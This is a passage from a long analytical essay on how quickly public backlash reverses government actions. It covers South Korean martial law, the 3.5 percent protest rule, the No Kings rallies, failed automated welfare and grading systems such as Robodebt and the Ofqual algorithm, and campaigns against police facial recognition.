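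South Koreans also remembered military rule. In May 1980 General Chun Doo-hwan extended martial law to the whole country and closed the Assembly. His troops crushed an uprising in Gwangju, leaving more than 200 people dead or missing. South Koreans did not win direct presidential elections until 1987. Someone who was 18 during the crackdown was 62 when Yoon appeared on television. Younger people knew the story from school and films, and many had joined the candlelight protests that led to another president's removal in 2017. These memories probably helped people recognize martial law as a threat sooner, but it is impossible to measure how much they sped up the response.

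The comparison with 1980 also shows that an unmistakable act and public opposition to it aren't enough to bring a quick reversal. Chun had an army willing to shoot, and reversing his takeover took seven years. In 2024, South Korea had a working legislature with the power to end martial law, and officers who hesitated to enforce it. Nepal had no equally quick legal way to remove its government, and 76 people died in its faster political collapse.

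### The 3.5 percent rule

Neither crowd came close to the size that many activists think they need. The best-known target comes from Erica Chenoweth, a Harvard political scientist. Chenoweth and Maria Stephan collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) explains that a campaign needed at least 1,000 participants to be included, and had to reach its goal within a year of its peak to count as a success.

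Chenoweth then compared each campaign's outcome with its peak participation, the share of the country's population that attended its largest event. No campaign that passed 3.5 percent had failed. Chenoweth presented this "3.5% rule" in a 2013 talk. According to The Commons Library, it built on earlier work by the political scientist Mark Lichbach.

In South Korea, 3.5 percent of the population would be about 1.8 million people. Police estimated that 200,000 people, or 0.4 percent, protested on the day of Yoon's impeachment. In Nepal the threshold would be about a million, far more than marched on parliament. Both cases are consistent with the 3.5 percent rule, which is only that campaigns above the threshold win. In *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (2024), Chenoweth points out that most successful nonviolent movements never reached it.

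The same paper reports an exception, Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014, which failed even though more than 6 percent of the population took part at its peak. Harvard Magazine reports a second, in Brunei. Chenoweth now calls the 3.5 percent figure a rule of thumb and warns that organization, momentum and leadership are probably as important as numbers. The campaigns in the data took place before anybody knew about the rule. A movement that gathers 3.5 percent of the population through a viral post may lack the years of organizing that earlier movements needed to draw that many people.

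Very few campaigns get that large, so even a perfect record would have been weak evidence. If ten campaigns passed the threshold and each had only a 74 percent chance of winning, all ten would still win about one time in 20. The threshold is also arbitrary. Convergence's *Magic Numbers Are No Shortcut to Strategy* notes that the Palestinian uprising of 1990 reached 3.45 percent in the data and failed, and that nobody should assume another 2,000 people would have ended the Israeli occupation. Many historical crowd sizes are rough estimates, so some campaigns could easily be on the wrong side of the threshold.

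A large crowd may be a sign that a government is already losing as well as a cause of its defeat. People join when the government looks weak, as they did in Leipzig after the police had pulled back.

### Why campaigns succeed less often

Nonviolent campaigns have become more common but less successful. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counted 96 that began between 2010 and 2019, up from 60 in the decade before.

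| Period | Success rate of nonviolent campaigns | Average peak participation |
|---|---|---|
| 1980s | Above 40% | About 2% |
| 1990s | 65% | 2.7% |
| 2010 to 2019 | Below 34% | 1.3% |

Armed campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8 percent of the time since 2010, so the decline is not a reason to prefer violence. Chenoweth's own lab reports on the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* page that about 90 percent of mass movements demanding democracy since 2010 have been defeated, which is a bleaker figure. It covers a narrower group of movements and may include more recent years, but the two figures differ enough that both should be treated as approximate.

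In 2020 Chenoweth attributed the declining success of nonviolent movements mostly to changes in the movements themselves, which had become smaller and relied too much on demonstrations, which disrupt a government less than strikes do. *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements* (Chenoweth 2025) put more weight on governments having learned to defeat them. The later explanation better accounts for why armed movements and campaigns for limited reforms have also become less successful, since a reliance on demonstrations can't explain why rebels are losing.

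Rulers use several methods to prevent the kind of hesitation among troops that helped save the Assembly in Seoul. They teach recruits that protesters work for foreign enemies, pay off their own inner circle, and remove officers whose loyalty they doubt. They divide the security forces so that a mutiny in one part does not spread. Yoon had done some of this. His defense minister and his head of military counterintelligence had both gone to his high school, but his orders still had to pass through colonels he had not chosen for their loyalty.

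### The No Kings protests

Americans have recently tried to reach the 3.5 percent threshold, which for the United States is nearly 12 million people. The "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump took place across the country on 14 June 2025, 18 October 2025 and 28 March 2026. The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project Chenoweth helped to found, and the data journalist G. Elliott Morris each estimated turnout independently of the organizers. The consortium adds up reports from individual events, and Morris did the same but included estimates for places that had no reported figure.

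| Protest | Estimated by | Participants | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Crowd Counting Consortium | 2 to 4.8 million | 0.6 to 1.4% |
| June 2025 | Morris | 4 to 6 million | 1.2 to 1.8% |
| October 2025 | Morris | 5 to 6.5 million | 1.5 to 1.9% |
| March 2026 | Organizers | More than 8 million | More than 2.3% |

Organizers have an interest in reporting high numbers, so the last row is not comparable with the others. Even if its figure is right, the largest protest fell about 4 million people short. The rule may not apply here, because it comes from campaigns to overthrow governments or win independence, while most people at these rallies wanted a president to respect legal limits.

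The protests produced no quick reversal like the one in Seoul. Trump dismissed the October rallies as a joke, and no major policy change clearly followed any of the three days of protest. The demonstrators objected to many things, not to a single decree that a legislature could cancel the same night. They also met in thousands of towns, which made it easy to take part but put little pressure on any one building or official.

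Their effect on elections may have been larger. Democrats won the governorships of Virginia and New Jersey two and a half weeks after the October protests, and both chambers of Congress a year later. But a president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and the anger behind the protests would have influenced votes even if nobody had marched.

Research on the Tea Party, an earlier American movement, offers a way to separate the two. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam et al., 2013) compared places where it rained on the day of the Tea Party rallies in April 2009 with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home for reasons unrelated to their politics. Where it was dry, more people attended, and Republicans did better in the 2010 elections, gaining well over one vote for each additional protester. Researchers could use the weather on the three No Kings days in the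 same way to estimate how many votes the marches moved in November 2026.

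## Backlash against automated government decisions

Unlike the No Kings protesters, people wrongly accused or downgraded by government software are usually contesting a single decision that officials could cancel overnight, such as a debt, a fraud finding or a grade. Even so, four well-known corrections took from four days to more than six years.

| Case | First use | First public complaint | Wide coverage | Reversal | Compensation |
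|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-level grades, England | August 2020 | July 2020, a warning by MPs | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | Teachers' grades restored, no general payments |
| Robodebt, Australia | 2015 | December 2016 | January 2017 | November 2019 | Refunds from 2020, settlements in 2020 and 2025 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2013 | August 2017, an ombudsman's report | September 2018 | October 2019 | From 2020 |
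| MiDAS, Michigan | October 2013 | April 2015, a lawsuit | 2016 | August 2015 | Settlement approved in January 2024 |

All four governments told people the outcome, so secrecy did not delay public reaction the way it had with wiretapping. But most people could not see how the software had reached the result or whether the method was legal.

### England's A-level grades

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Universities still needed A-level results to admit students, so the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator did not simply use the predictions. Teachers tended to be optimistic, and using their predictions would have raised the share of A* grades,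 the highest, from 7.7 to 13.9 percent in a year.

Ofqual instead predicted how many students at each school would get each grade in each subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The exam boards then assigned the grades in the order teachers had ranked the students.

Suppose 10 percent of a school's history students got an A in past years, 40 percent a B and 50 percent a C, and this year's 20 students are about as strong. The top two get an A, the next eight a B and the last ten a C. If their teacher had predicted five As, the students ranked third, fourth and fifth drop to a B, however good their own work was.

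A few past students are a poor guide to a school's future results, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' predictions in small classes. It measured class size by

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

where n₁ is the number of students this year and n₂ the number in the historical data. When H was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. When it was above 15, only the model counted. In between, the teachers' grades had a weight of (15 − H)/10. With 12 students this year and 8 in the historical data, H is 9.6, so the teachers' grades count for 54 percent and the model for 46 percent.

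Students in small classes did better because teachers were generous. In Latin, the share of grades at A or above was 19.7 percentage points higher than the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in mathematics. From 2019, the share also rose by 4.7 points at private schools, which tend to have smaller classes, but by only 0.3 at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual considered such differences normal and found no evidence of bias, but in the previous year the changes at these two types of school had differed by only 0.8 points.

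Students received their results on Thursday 13 August. The process had lowered 39.1 percent of 718,276 grades, most of them by one grade, and raised about 2 percent.

A parliamentary committee had warned the government on 10 July that the appeals process could be unfair to disadvantaged students, according to the Inverness Courier's *Timeline*. Scotland lowered about 125,000 results on 4 August and restored them a week later. On 15 August the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, still promised that there would be "no U-turn". Hundreds of students protested in London the next day, and on 17 August the government gave students the grades their teachers had assigned.

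### How Robodebt created false debts

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, also relied on a statistical shortcut. It paid benefits based on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual income. Under the scheme Australians came to call Robodebt, Centrelink compared the two sets of records. If they differed and the recipient did not explain why, it assumed the person had earned the same amount every fortnight.

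A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job and correctly receives A$500 in each of the other 13 fortnights.

| | Her real income while on benefits | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 |
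| Reduction in benefit | A$0 | 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 |
| Correct payment | A$500 | A$50 |
| Debt over 13 fortnights | A$0 | 13 × A$450 = A$5,850 |

With the automatic 10 percent recovery fee that Centrelink charged on some debts, her bill would come to A$6,435. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income all year, but many people claim benefits because their income is irregular.

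Centrelink had used tax data for about 20 years, but its staff had previously investigated discrepancies themselves. Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and background*, the opening chapter of a Senate inquiry's report, describes how the new system passed this work to recipients. They had to explain differences in records that went back to 2010, often by finding old payslips. At first, Centrelink directed people who called about a letter to its website or phone service.

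### Three years of complaints

The scheme began as a pilot in early 2015 and attracted little public attention until late 2016, when Centrelink was sending about 20,000 letters a week. People then began to complain to journalists and on social media. Lyndsey Jackson, the main organizer of the #NotMyDebt campaign, dates its start to 30 December 2016, according to RealKM's *NotMyDebt* (2019). A few volunteers ran a website that collected people's stories and explained how to appeal. The activist group GetUp! created an automated appeal template, which The Turing Way, an online guide to research practice, describes as a clever imitation of the government's automation.

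People mobilized within weeks, and official inquiries soon followed. In April 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, made eight recommendations, including clearer letters and more help for recipients. The department accepted them all. But the recommendations left the averaging in place, and some welfare groups told the Senate inquiry that the scheme would still be fundamentally flawed.

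Many people who challenged their debts won. The Senate inquiry heard from a man whose A$3,000 debt fell to A$50 and from a pensioner whose A$7,000 debt fell to zero. From early 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, found that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal these first-level decisions. They were unpublished and did not bind Centrelink in other cases, so it could cancel one person's debt and keep sending letters to others.

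Lawyers needed a test case in a higher court. Madeleine Masterton sued in February 2019, but Centrelink recalculated her debt as zero, which ended the dispute without a ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato, a second plaintiff represented by Victoria Legal Aid, kept her case going after the government canceled her debt too. On 19 November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone. Eight days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt had no valid basis.

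That was almost three years after the first public complaints. The scheme had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

### Robodebt's costs

In May 2020 the government promised to refund the money. That November it settled a class action for A$112 million in compensation, on top of the refunds and canceled debts. Full disclosure of what officials had known took longer. A new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, in August 2022, and it reported on 7 July 2023. Albanese quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

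The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* says the commissioner found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of legal foundation. So concealment did delay public awareness of the problem. People knew about the letters in 2016, but not that government lawyers had advised before the scheme started that averaging did not comply with the law.

This evidence helped the victims reopen their case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Investigations of individuals took even longer. The National Anti-Corruption Commission published *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), its report on six people referred by the Royal Commission, in March 2026, more than nine years after the first complaints.

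### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications to check. The model was trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect, and it gave each new one a score between 0 and 1. Staff checked the applications with the highest scores but did not see the reasons for the scores.

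For several years, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. If officials had checked foreign parents more often in the past, and so found more of their mistakes, the model would give a foreign parent a higher score than a Dutch parent with an otherwise identical application. If the authority then retrained the model on the new checks, the extra mistakes that staff found among foreign parents would seem to confirm the difference. The authority removed nationality from the model in 2018, and the Dutch data protection regulator later ruled that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

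A high score from the model led only to a check. The worst harm came afterwards, when the authority treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming everything. A parent who had received €12,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid €300 of her own share could have to repay all of it. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. The model did not select all of the victims. In 2014, the authority stopped the benefits of about 300 families because they used the same childcare agency, which it suspected of fraud. It is unclear how many victims would have escaped harm without the model.

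Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for parents at that agency, spent years fighting the authority over individual files. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman found that the authority had treated the families unfairly and recommended compensation. The case attracted little public attention until September 2018, when the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws began to report on it. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept demanding documents from ministers. Omtzigt belonged to a governing party, so the government could not easily dismiss his questions as opposition tactics.

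The country's highest administrative court contributed to the delay by supporting the all-or-nothing repayments for years, until October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000. The cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, two years and four months after the wide coverage began.

The resignation had limited political consequences. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election two months later, and he led the next government. Compensation was slow, partly because officials had to reconstruct old files for tens of thousands of parents.

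### Michigan's false fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse people of fraud as well as select cases to review. From October 2013, its Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared benefit claims with employers' records. Lawsuits described how the software spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did over fortnights. It then sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the worker no longer used. If the worker did not reply within ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud.

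Penalties could reach four times the disputed benefits, and the state took them from wages and tax refunds. MiDAS searched claims from the previous six years, so some people first learned of the accusation long after they had found new jobs. Jason Doss, a Detroit-area worker, told Bridge Magazine that losing money from each paycheck was "like being robbed".

The often-quoted 93 percent error rate for MiDAS comes from the state's own review of more than 20,000 fraud findings that no human had checked. It does not apply to findings that MiDAS contributed to but staff handled. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the total number of people falsely accused at about 40,000.

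The United Auto Workers union and the Sugar Law Center, a legal aid group, sued in federal court in April 2015. The state stopped the automatic findings that August. It settled this suit in February 2017 and agreed to review cases and refund people it had wrongly accused (Michigan Public, *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*, 2017).

A second lawsuit, filed in September 2015, sought damages for the seizures. It reached the Michigan Supreme Court twice, and in 2022 the court ruled that the victims could seek money for violations of their constitutional rights. The state then agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. Bridge Michigan (2024) reports that the class included about 3,200 people, or roughly one in twelve of those falsely accused.

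The settlement excluded many others because the state had taken their money too early. Michigan allows only six months to give notice of such claims, and the settlement covered only people who first lost money after a cutoff date (Michigan Public, 2022). A long recognition delay can therefore leave victims without compensation even if they eventually win.

### Why corrections took days or years

One difference was how many people were harmed at once. In England, results released on a single morning lowered about 280,000 grades, and newsrooms had known the date for months. In Michigan, 40,000 false accusations over 22 months came to about 60 a day in a state of ten million people. Robodebt fits this pattern, since people complained in large numbers only after Centrelink greatly increased the number of letters it sent.

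Victims also needed to find one another. English students could compare results with classmates the same day, and teachers could confirm that something was wrong. Parents in the Netherlands and workers in Michigan received separate letters about what looked like private problems, and many only learned of the others through lawyers and journalists. But contact between victims was not enough to stop Robodebt quickly. Jackson's *Resisting Algorithms of Mass Destruction* reports that #NotMyDebt had a website within three days. The scheme still continued for almost three years. The campaign shortened the mobilization delay much more than the correction delay.

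The burden of proof helps explain the rest of that delay. Centrelink could raise a debt when someone didn't respond, so it benefited when people had lost payslips or were too tired to argue. The Senate inquiry found that some people paid debts they did not believe they owed because a challenge seemed too difficult or stressful. Others assumed the government wouldn't make a mistake. Each successful challenge canceled only one debt, so the method could stay in use even after thousands of people had proved it wrong.

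English schools faced a similar burden because they could appeal only with evidence that their past results were misleading. Many students would probably have waited months if they had needed to appeal one by one, but public pressure made the government withdraw the model for everyone.

Shame also kept people quiet. An accusation of welfare fraud is hard to mention to neighbors or colleagues, especially when ministers keep talking about cheats. The Royal Commission found that fraud in the Australian welfare system was minuscule, according to the Attorney-General's summary. The commission also recommended that the agency avoid language that reinforces stigma, and it criticized a minister for using recipients' information in the media to discourage complaints. A student whose teacher had predicted an A had no similar reason to keep quiet. The evidence about shame comes mostly from testimony,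 so nobody can say how many months it delayed the backlash.

How difficult and expensive a mistake is to correct may matter just as much. England's government already had the teachers' grades and could restore them in a day, although universities then had to find places for more students. Australia had forecast A$3.7 billion of savings from its wider welfare compliance program, and admitting that averaging was unlawful meant paying large refunds. Officials who had ignored legal advice also had their own reasons to delay. Four cases are too few to rank these causes, particularly because the English students had nearly all the advantages.

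### SyRI

A Dutch lawsuit shows that automated government decisions can be corrected without a large group of victims. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined government data such as work, tax, debt and housing records to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Parliament authorized it in 2014, and several cities used it to examine poorer neighborhoods. The government didn't notify the people it flagged, so hardly anyone could know that the system had affected them.

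In March 2018 a group of civil liberties organizations and two well-known writers sued the Dutch state over the SyRI law, and the country's largest trade union later joined them. Less than two years later, on 5 February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

Dutch law allows organizations to sue on behalf of a general interest, so the groups challenging SyRI didn't need an identifiable victim, as American courts had required in the wiretapping cases. They also didn't have to prove how a secret system worked, a burden that had defeated many individuals. The government refused to reveal SyRI's risk model, and the judges held this against the state because neither they nor citizens could check the system. Shame didn't deter the challenge either, since nobody had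 to admit publicly to being a suspect.

The lawsuit was faster than the campaigns of the Dutch parents and the Australian debtors, but it came more than three years after the law. The organizations had to learn about the system, raise money and prepare the case. They won while the childcare scandal was making national news, which may have made the judges more alert to the danger, though the ruling rested on human rights law. The ruling ended the system, but Parliament later passed another law on data sharing between public bodies and private companies, which critics call "Super SyRI".

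### Child benefit and travel records in 2025

In 2025 the UK tax authority, HMRC, repeated the mistake of treating incomplete data as proof. It matched child benefit claims against international travel records to find parents who had moved abroad, and stopped payments to about 23,500 families, many of whom had only been on holiday. Some parents in Northern Ireland had flown out of Belfast and returned through Dublin. Because there are no routine passport checks on the Irish land border, they appeared never to have come home. HMRC asked parents to prove they still lived in the UK.

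The Guardian and the Belfast news site The Detail reported the problem in late October 2025, weeks after the large-scale suspensions began. HMRC soon apologized, started to review the cases and said it would contact parents before stopping their payments. It later acknowledged that most of the families had been eligible all along.

The response was slower than the one to England's exam grades but faster than the one to Robodebt, and the circumstances also fell between the two. The suspensions affected thousands of families within a short time, and the Dublin flights gave journalists a pattern that readers could understand at once. Child benefit also carries little stigma because most families with children can claim it. Parents still had the burden of proof, but many could meet it with a payslip or a letter from a school. Restoring a monthly payment also costs a government much less than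 refunding years of debts. HMRC changed how it treated parents but kept using travel data for automated checks.

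## Campaigns against police facial recognition

The British parents, like the Australian debtors before them, objected to a government system after it had harmed them. Opponents of police facial recognition started earlier. San Francisco banned city departments from using the technology in May 2019, more than a year before newspapers reported the first widely known case of police wrongly arresting an American because of it.

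Facial recognition software measures a face and looks for similar measurements in a database. In live facial recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and the software compares their faces with a watchlist of wanted people. In a retrospective search, officers start from an existing picture, such as a still from a shop's security camera, and look for the same face among police photographs.

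### From the Super Bowl to San Francisco

On 28 January 2001, police in Tampa, Florida, scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl, the final of the American football season. They did so in total secrecy but with the league's cooperation, according to Time's *Welcome to the Snooper Bowl*. The scan became public three days later, when Trigaux (2001) reported in the St. Petersburg Times that police had checked about 100,000 fans and workers against files of known criminals. The ACLU (2001) called for public hearings the next day. Police officials replied that stores and banks film people all the time, according to ABC News' *Biometrics Used to Detect Criminals at Super Bowl*.

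The alarm over facial recognition at the 2001 Super Bowl in Tampa did not last. That summer the city's police connected the software to street cameras, and the ACLU asked for records. Marshall (2001), in *Use of Facial Recognition at Super Bowl and in Tampa*, was still threatening to sue for the records in late November. By then the attacks of 11 September had made it much harder to campaign against a security technology.

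The technology also worked too poorly to frighten many people. IAPP's *This week in privacy history the snooper bowl* (2010) says the police identified no criminals at the game and that the street system failed too. ACLU's *Firm Defends "Snooper Bowl" Technology* (2001), however, repeats a news report that police caught a few pickpockets and ticket scalpers at the game. Tampa gave up the street system in 2003. By 2010 officers were having more success with a less conspicuous method. They photographed drivers at traffic stops and compared the pictures with 7.5 million mugshots, and these comparisons had led to more than 500 arrests.

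Two studies revived the issue. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (2016), from Georgetown University's privacy center, estimated that police could search photographs, many from driver's licenses, of about half of all American adults. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender. The programs were wrong for up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. These results gave campaigners a clear reason to ask how well police software worked on black faces, although identifying someone is a different task from guessing their gender.

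The ACLU then used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon objected that the ACLU had used a looser setting than the company recommended for police work. Still, the test gave the campaign prominent examples of misidentification without anyone having to be arrested first.

### How the local campaigns worked

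Supervisor Aaron Peskin introduced San Francisco's ordinance in January 2019, and the Board of Supervisors approved it by 8 votes to 1 on 14 May, with a second vote due a week later. Catherine Stefani, who cast the only vote against it, said that amendments had not answered her questions about public safety, according to VentureBeat's *San Francisco first in nation to ban facial recognition software* (2019).

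The ban was part of a broader law on surveillance. According to the Tenth Amendment Center (2019), city departments must get the board's approval before they seek money for new surveillance technology. They must also publish impact reports and undergo annual audits, according to EPIC's *San Francisco Bans Facial Recognition* (2019). If officials obey such a law, there is no concealment delay, because they disclose a system before they buy it. The law also gives opponents a public vote at which they can object.

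Campaigners in each city could build on earlier ordinances and existing groups. Brian Hofer, who chaired Oakland's privacy commission, had helped draft similar ordinances for Santa Clara, Davis, Berkeley, Oakland, Palo Alto and the BART rail system, according to Golden Gate Xpress. ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Approves Historic Face Surveillance Ban* lists civil rights, racial justice, LGBTQ, homeless and immigrant advocates as the coalition behind the San Francisco law. These groups already had members and staff, so most of the organizing that Olson thought so difficult was done. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans within about two months of San Francisco's, and Boston followed in June 2020.

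Documented errors helped persuade officials. The Los Angeles Times article *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019) traces the city's law to the case of Denise Green. A license plate reader, a related technology, mistook her car for a stolen one, and six officers forced her to her knees at gunpoint. The stop took place in 2009, ten years before the ban, although the newspaper dates it to 2014, the year an appeals court revived her lawsuit.

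The best-known error with facial recognition itself came later, in January 2020, when Detroit-area police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours because software had matched his driver's license photograph to a shoplifter. The New York Times reported the case that June. A 2024 settlement prohibited Detroit's police from arresting anyone based solely on a facial recognition match.

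San Francisco's ban, as passed, exempted the airport and the port, did not cover private companies, and let police use footage from private cameras (Burt, 2019, *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use*).

### Clearview AI

While cities debated police databases, the small New York company that became Clearview AI was building a much larger one. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz started the company in 2017. Its software copied photographs from Facebook, YouTube, Venmo and millions of other websites without permission, and by early 2020 it had collected more than three billion. An officer could upload a picture of a stranger and get other pictures of the same person, with links to the source pages.

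Clearview offered free trials to individual officers. As a result, many departments used the software without making a purchase that a council might have noticed. Indiana's state police were using it by February 2019, and the company said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had tried it within a year. A researcher found company documents in a reply to a public records request and passed them to Kashmir Hill of the New York Times. Hill asked officers to run her photograph through the app, and the company contacted some of them to ask whether they were talking to the media. Her article appeared on 18 January 2020. The concealment delay was about eleven months from the first known police use, or two to three years from the company's founding.

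Within a week of the company's exposure, New Jersey's attorney general told prosecutors to stop using Clearview. The ACLU sued in May 2020 under a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get consent before collecting people's biometric data. In a settlement two years later, Clearview agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States and, for five years, to all state and local agencies in Illinois. Police elsewhere could keep using the database, which has since grown to more than 50 billion images, and the exposure had made the company famous among them.

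### The summer of 2020

The protests after the murder of George Floyd on 25 May 2020 put pressure on technology companies that had been selling to police. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the general facial recognition business. On 10 June, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and it later made the suspension indefinite. Microsoft said on 11 June that it would not sell the technology to American police until a national law regulated it.

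All three companies acted within 17 days of the murder, after two years of pressure from researchers and civil liberties groups. But none was a leading supplier to the police. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview kept selling, so most police departments still had the same software after the moratoriums.

In Britain, South Wales Police used facial recognition to scan Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, while he was shopping in December 2017 and again at a protest the following March. Bridges challenged the force in court with the human rights group Liberty. He lost in the High Court in 2019 but won in the Court of Appeal on 11 August 2020, two years and eight months after the first scan. The judges found that officers had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. They also found that the force had not properly assessed the effect on privacy or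 checked whether the software was biased.

However, the Court of Appeal rejected Bridges's argument that the scans were a disproportionate intrusion. The police could therefore comply by writing better rules, and South Wales Police eventually resumed the scans.

### Reclaim Your Face

Campaigners in the European Union wanted a ban rather than better paperwork. In November 2020 a coalition coordinated by European Digital Rights, a network of civil liberties groups, launched Reclaim Your Face. The campaign collected fewer than 100,000 signatures for a European Citizens' Initiative, a petition that the European Commission must formally consider if a million people sign.

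The campaign had more success with officials. The EU's data protection authorities called for a ban in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed an AI law with wide exceptions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban all live facial recognition in public places. National governments wanted to keep it for their police, and in December 2023 negotiators agreed on a ban with exceptions.

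Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, a little over four years after the campaign began. It prohibits police from using live facial recognition in public places except when strictly necessary to

- search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a foreseeable terrorist attack
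- find suspects in serious crimes on a fixed list, such as murder, rape and armed robbery

A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and a country must pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions. Article 5 also bans companies from building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, which is what Clearview did.

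Reclaim Your Face failed to prevent these exceptions or to get retrospective searches banned. The act classes those searches as high-risk and regulates them instead. It also exempts national security. The difference between live and retrospective searches is smaller than it sounds, because police can record a demonstration and identify the people in it the next day. Hungary's 2025 law on identifying people at banned Pride marches was an early test of the act's protections.

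### Bans that did not last

Several American bans weakened once public attention moved on.

| Place | Ban | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | May 2019 | Police asked other agencies to run searches for them, and in March 2024 voters loosened the rules on new surveillance technology |
| New Orleans | December 2020 | The council allowed searches for suspects in violent crimes in July 2022, and police later received live alerts from a private network |
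| Virginia | July 2021 | The legislature allowed local police to use the technology again from July 2022 |

Virginia required local police to get the legislature's specific permission to use facial recognition. A year later it replaced this near-total ban with conditions, including a minimum accuracy of 98 percent in federal tests and a rule that a match alone cannot justify an arrest.

New Orleans changed its law during a rise in murders, but its police went further than the new law allowed. From early 2023, officers received alerts on their phones when cameras belonging to Project NOLA, a private nonprofit, recognized a wanted person. The city's rules allowed police to search only for particular suspects and required several checks. The Washington Post revealed the practice in May 2025, a month after the police chief had paused the alerts. The practice had stayed hidden from the public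 for about two years, even though the city had already debated facial recognition publicly twice.

Police in San Francisco and New Orleans both got around facial recognition rules with outside help. A ban on what a department may own or operate does little if officers can ask another organization for the results, and it gives them a reason not to disclose that they asked.

### Live facial recognition in Britain

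Britain has never banned police facial recognition. Thirteen forces in England and Wales now use it live, and London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned more than 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Will Scotland be the first nation to pass primary legislation* (2026). In January 2026 the government said it would increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans* (2026). The Met planned to mount cameras on lampposts across the West End by the end of the year.

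No act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) explains that the Met relies on its own policy, data protection law and the general powers of the police. Shaun Thompson, whom officers stopped in 2024 after a false match, challenged that policy with Silkie Carlo of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. The police had learned from Bridges how to write rules that a court would accept, and the High Court dismissed the case on 21 April 2026 because it found that the Met's revised policy restricted officers enough.

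The UK government admits that the present rules are a patchwork. According to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*, a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 drew 13,845 responses, and many respondents argued that facial recognition should be exceptional rather than routine. Railway police began their own trial at London Bridge station the day before the consultation closed. In November the government promised a law and a regulator that could pause deployments, but it also planned to use facial recognition for general immigration enforcement.

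Policing minister Sarah Jones says the public "by and large" supports the technology. In TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complains that the government held on to the responses for more than six months while the cameras spread. Both may be right, since people can support the cameras and still want limits. But the delay favors the police, because Parliament will be deciding how to regulate equipment that many forces have already bought and come to depend on.

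### Accuracy and effectiveness

The police have a serious case for using live facial recognition. The Met credits it with 962 arrests in the year to September 2025. During a six-month pilot in Croydon, more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the police reported over 170 arrests and one false alert.

Results elsewhere are much weaker. The Hampshire and Suffolk figures below come from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

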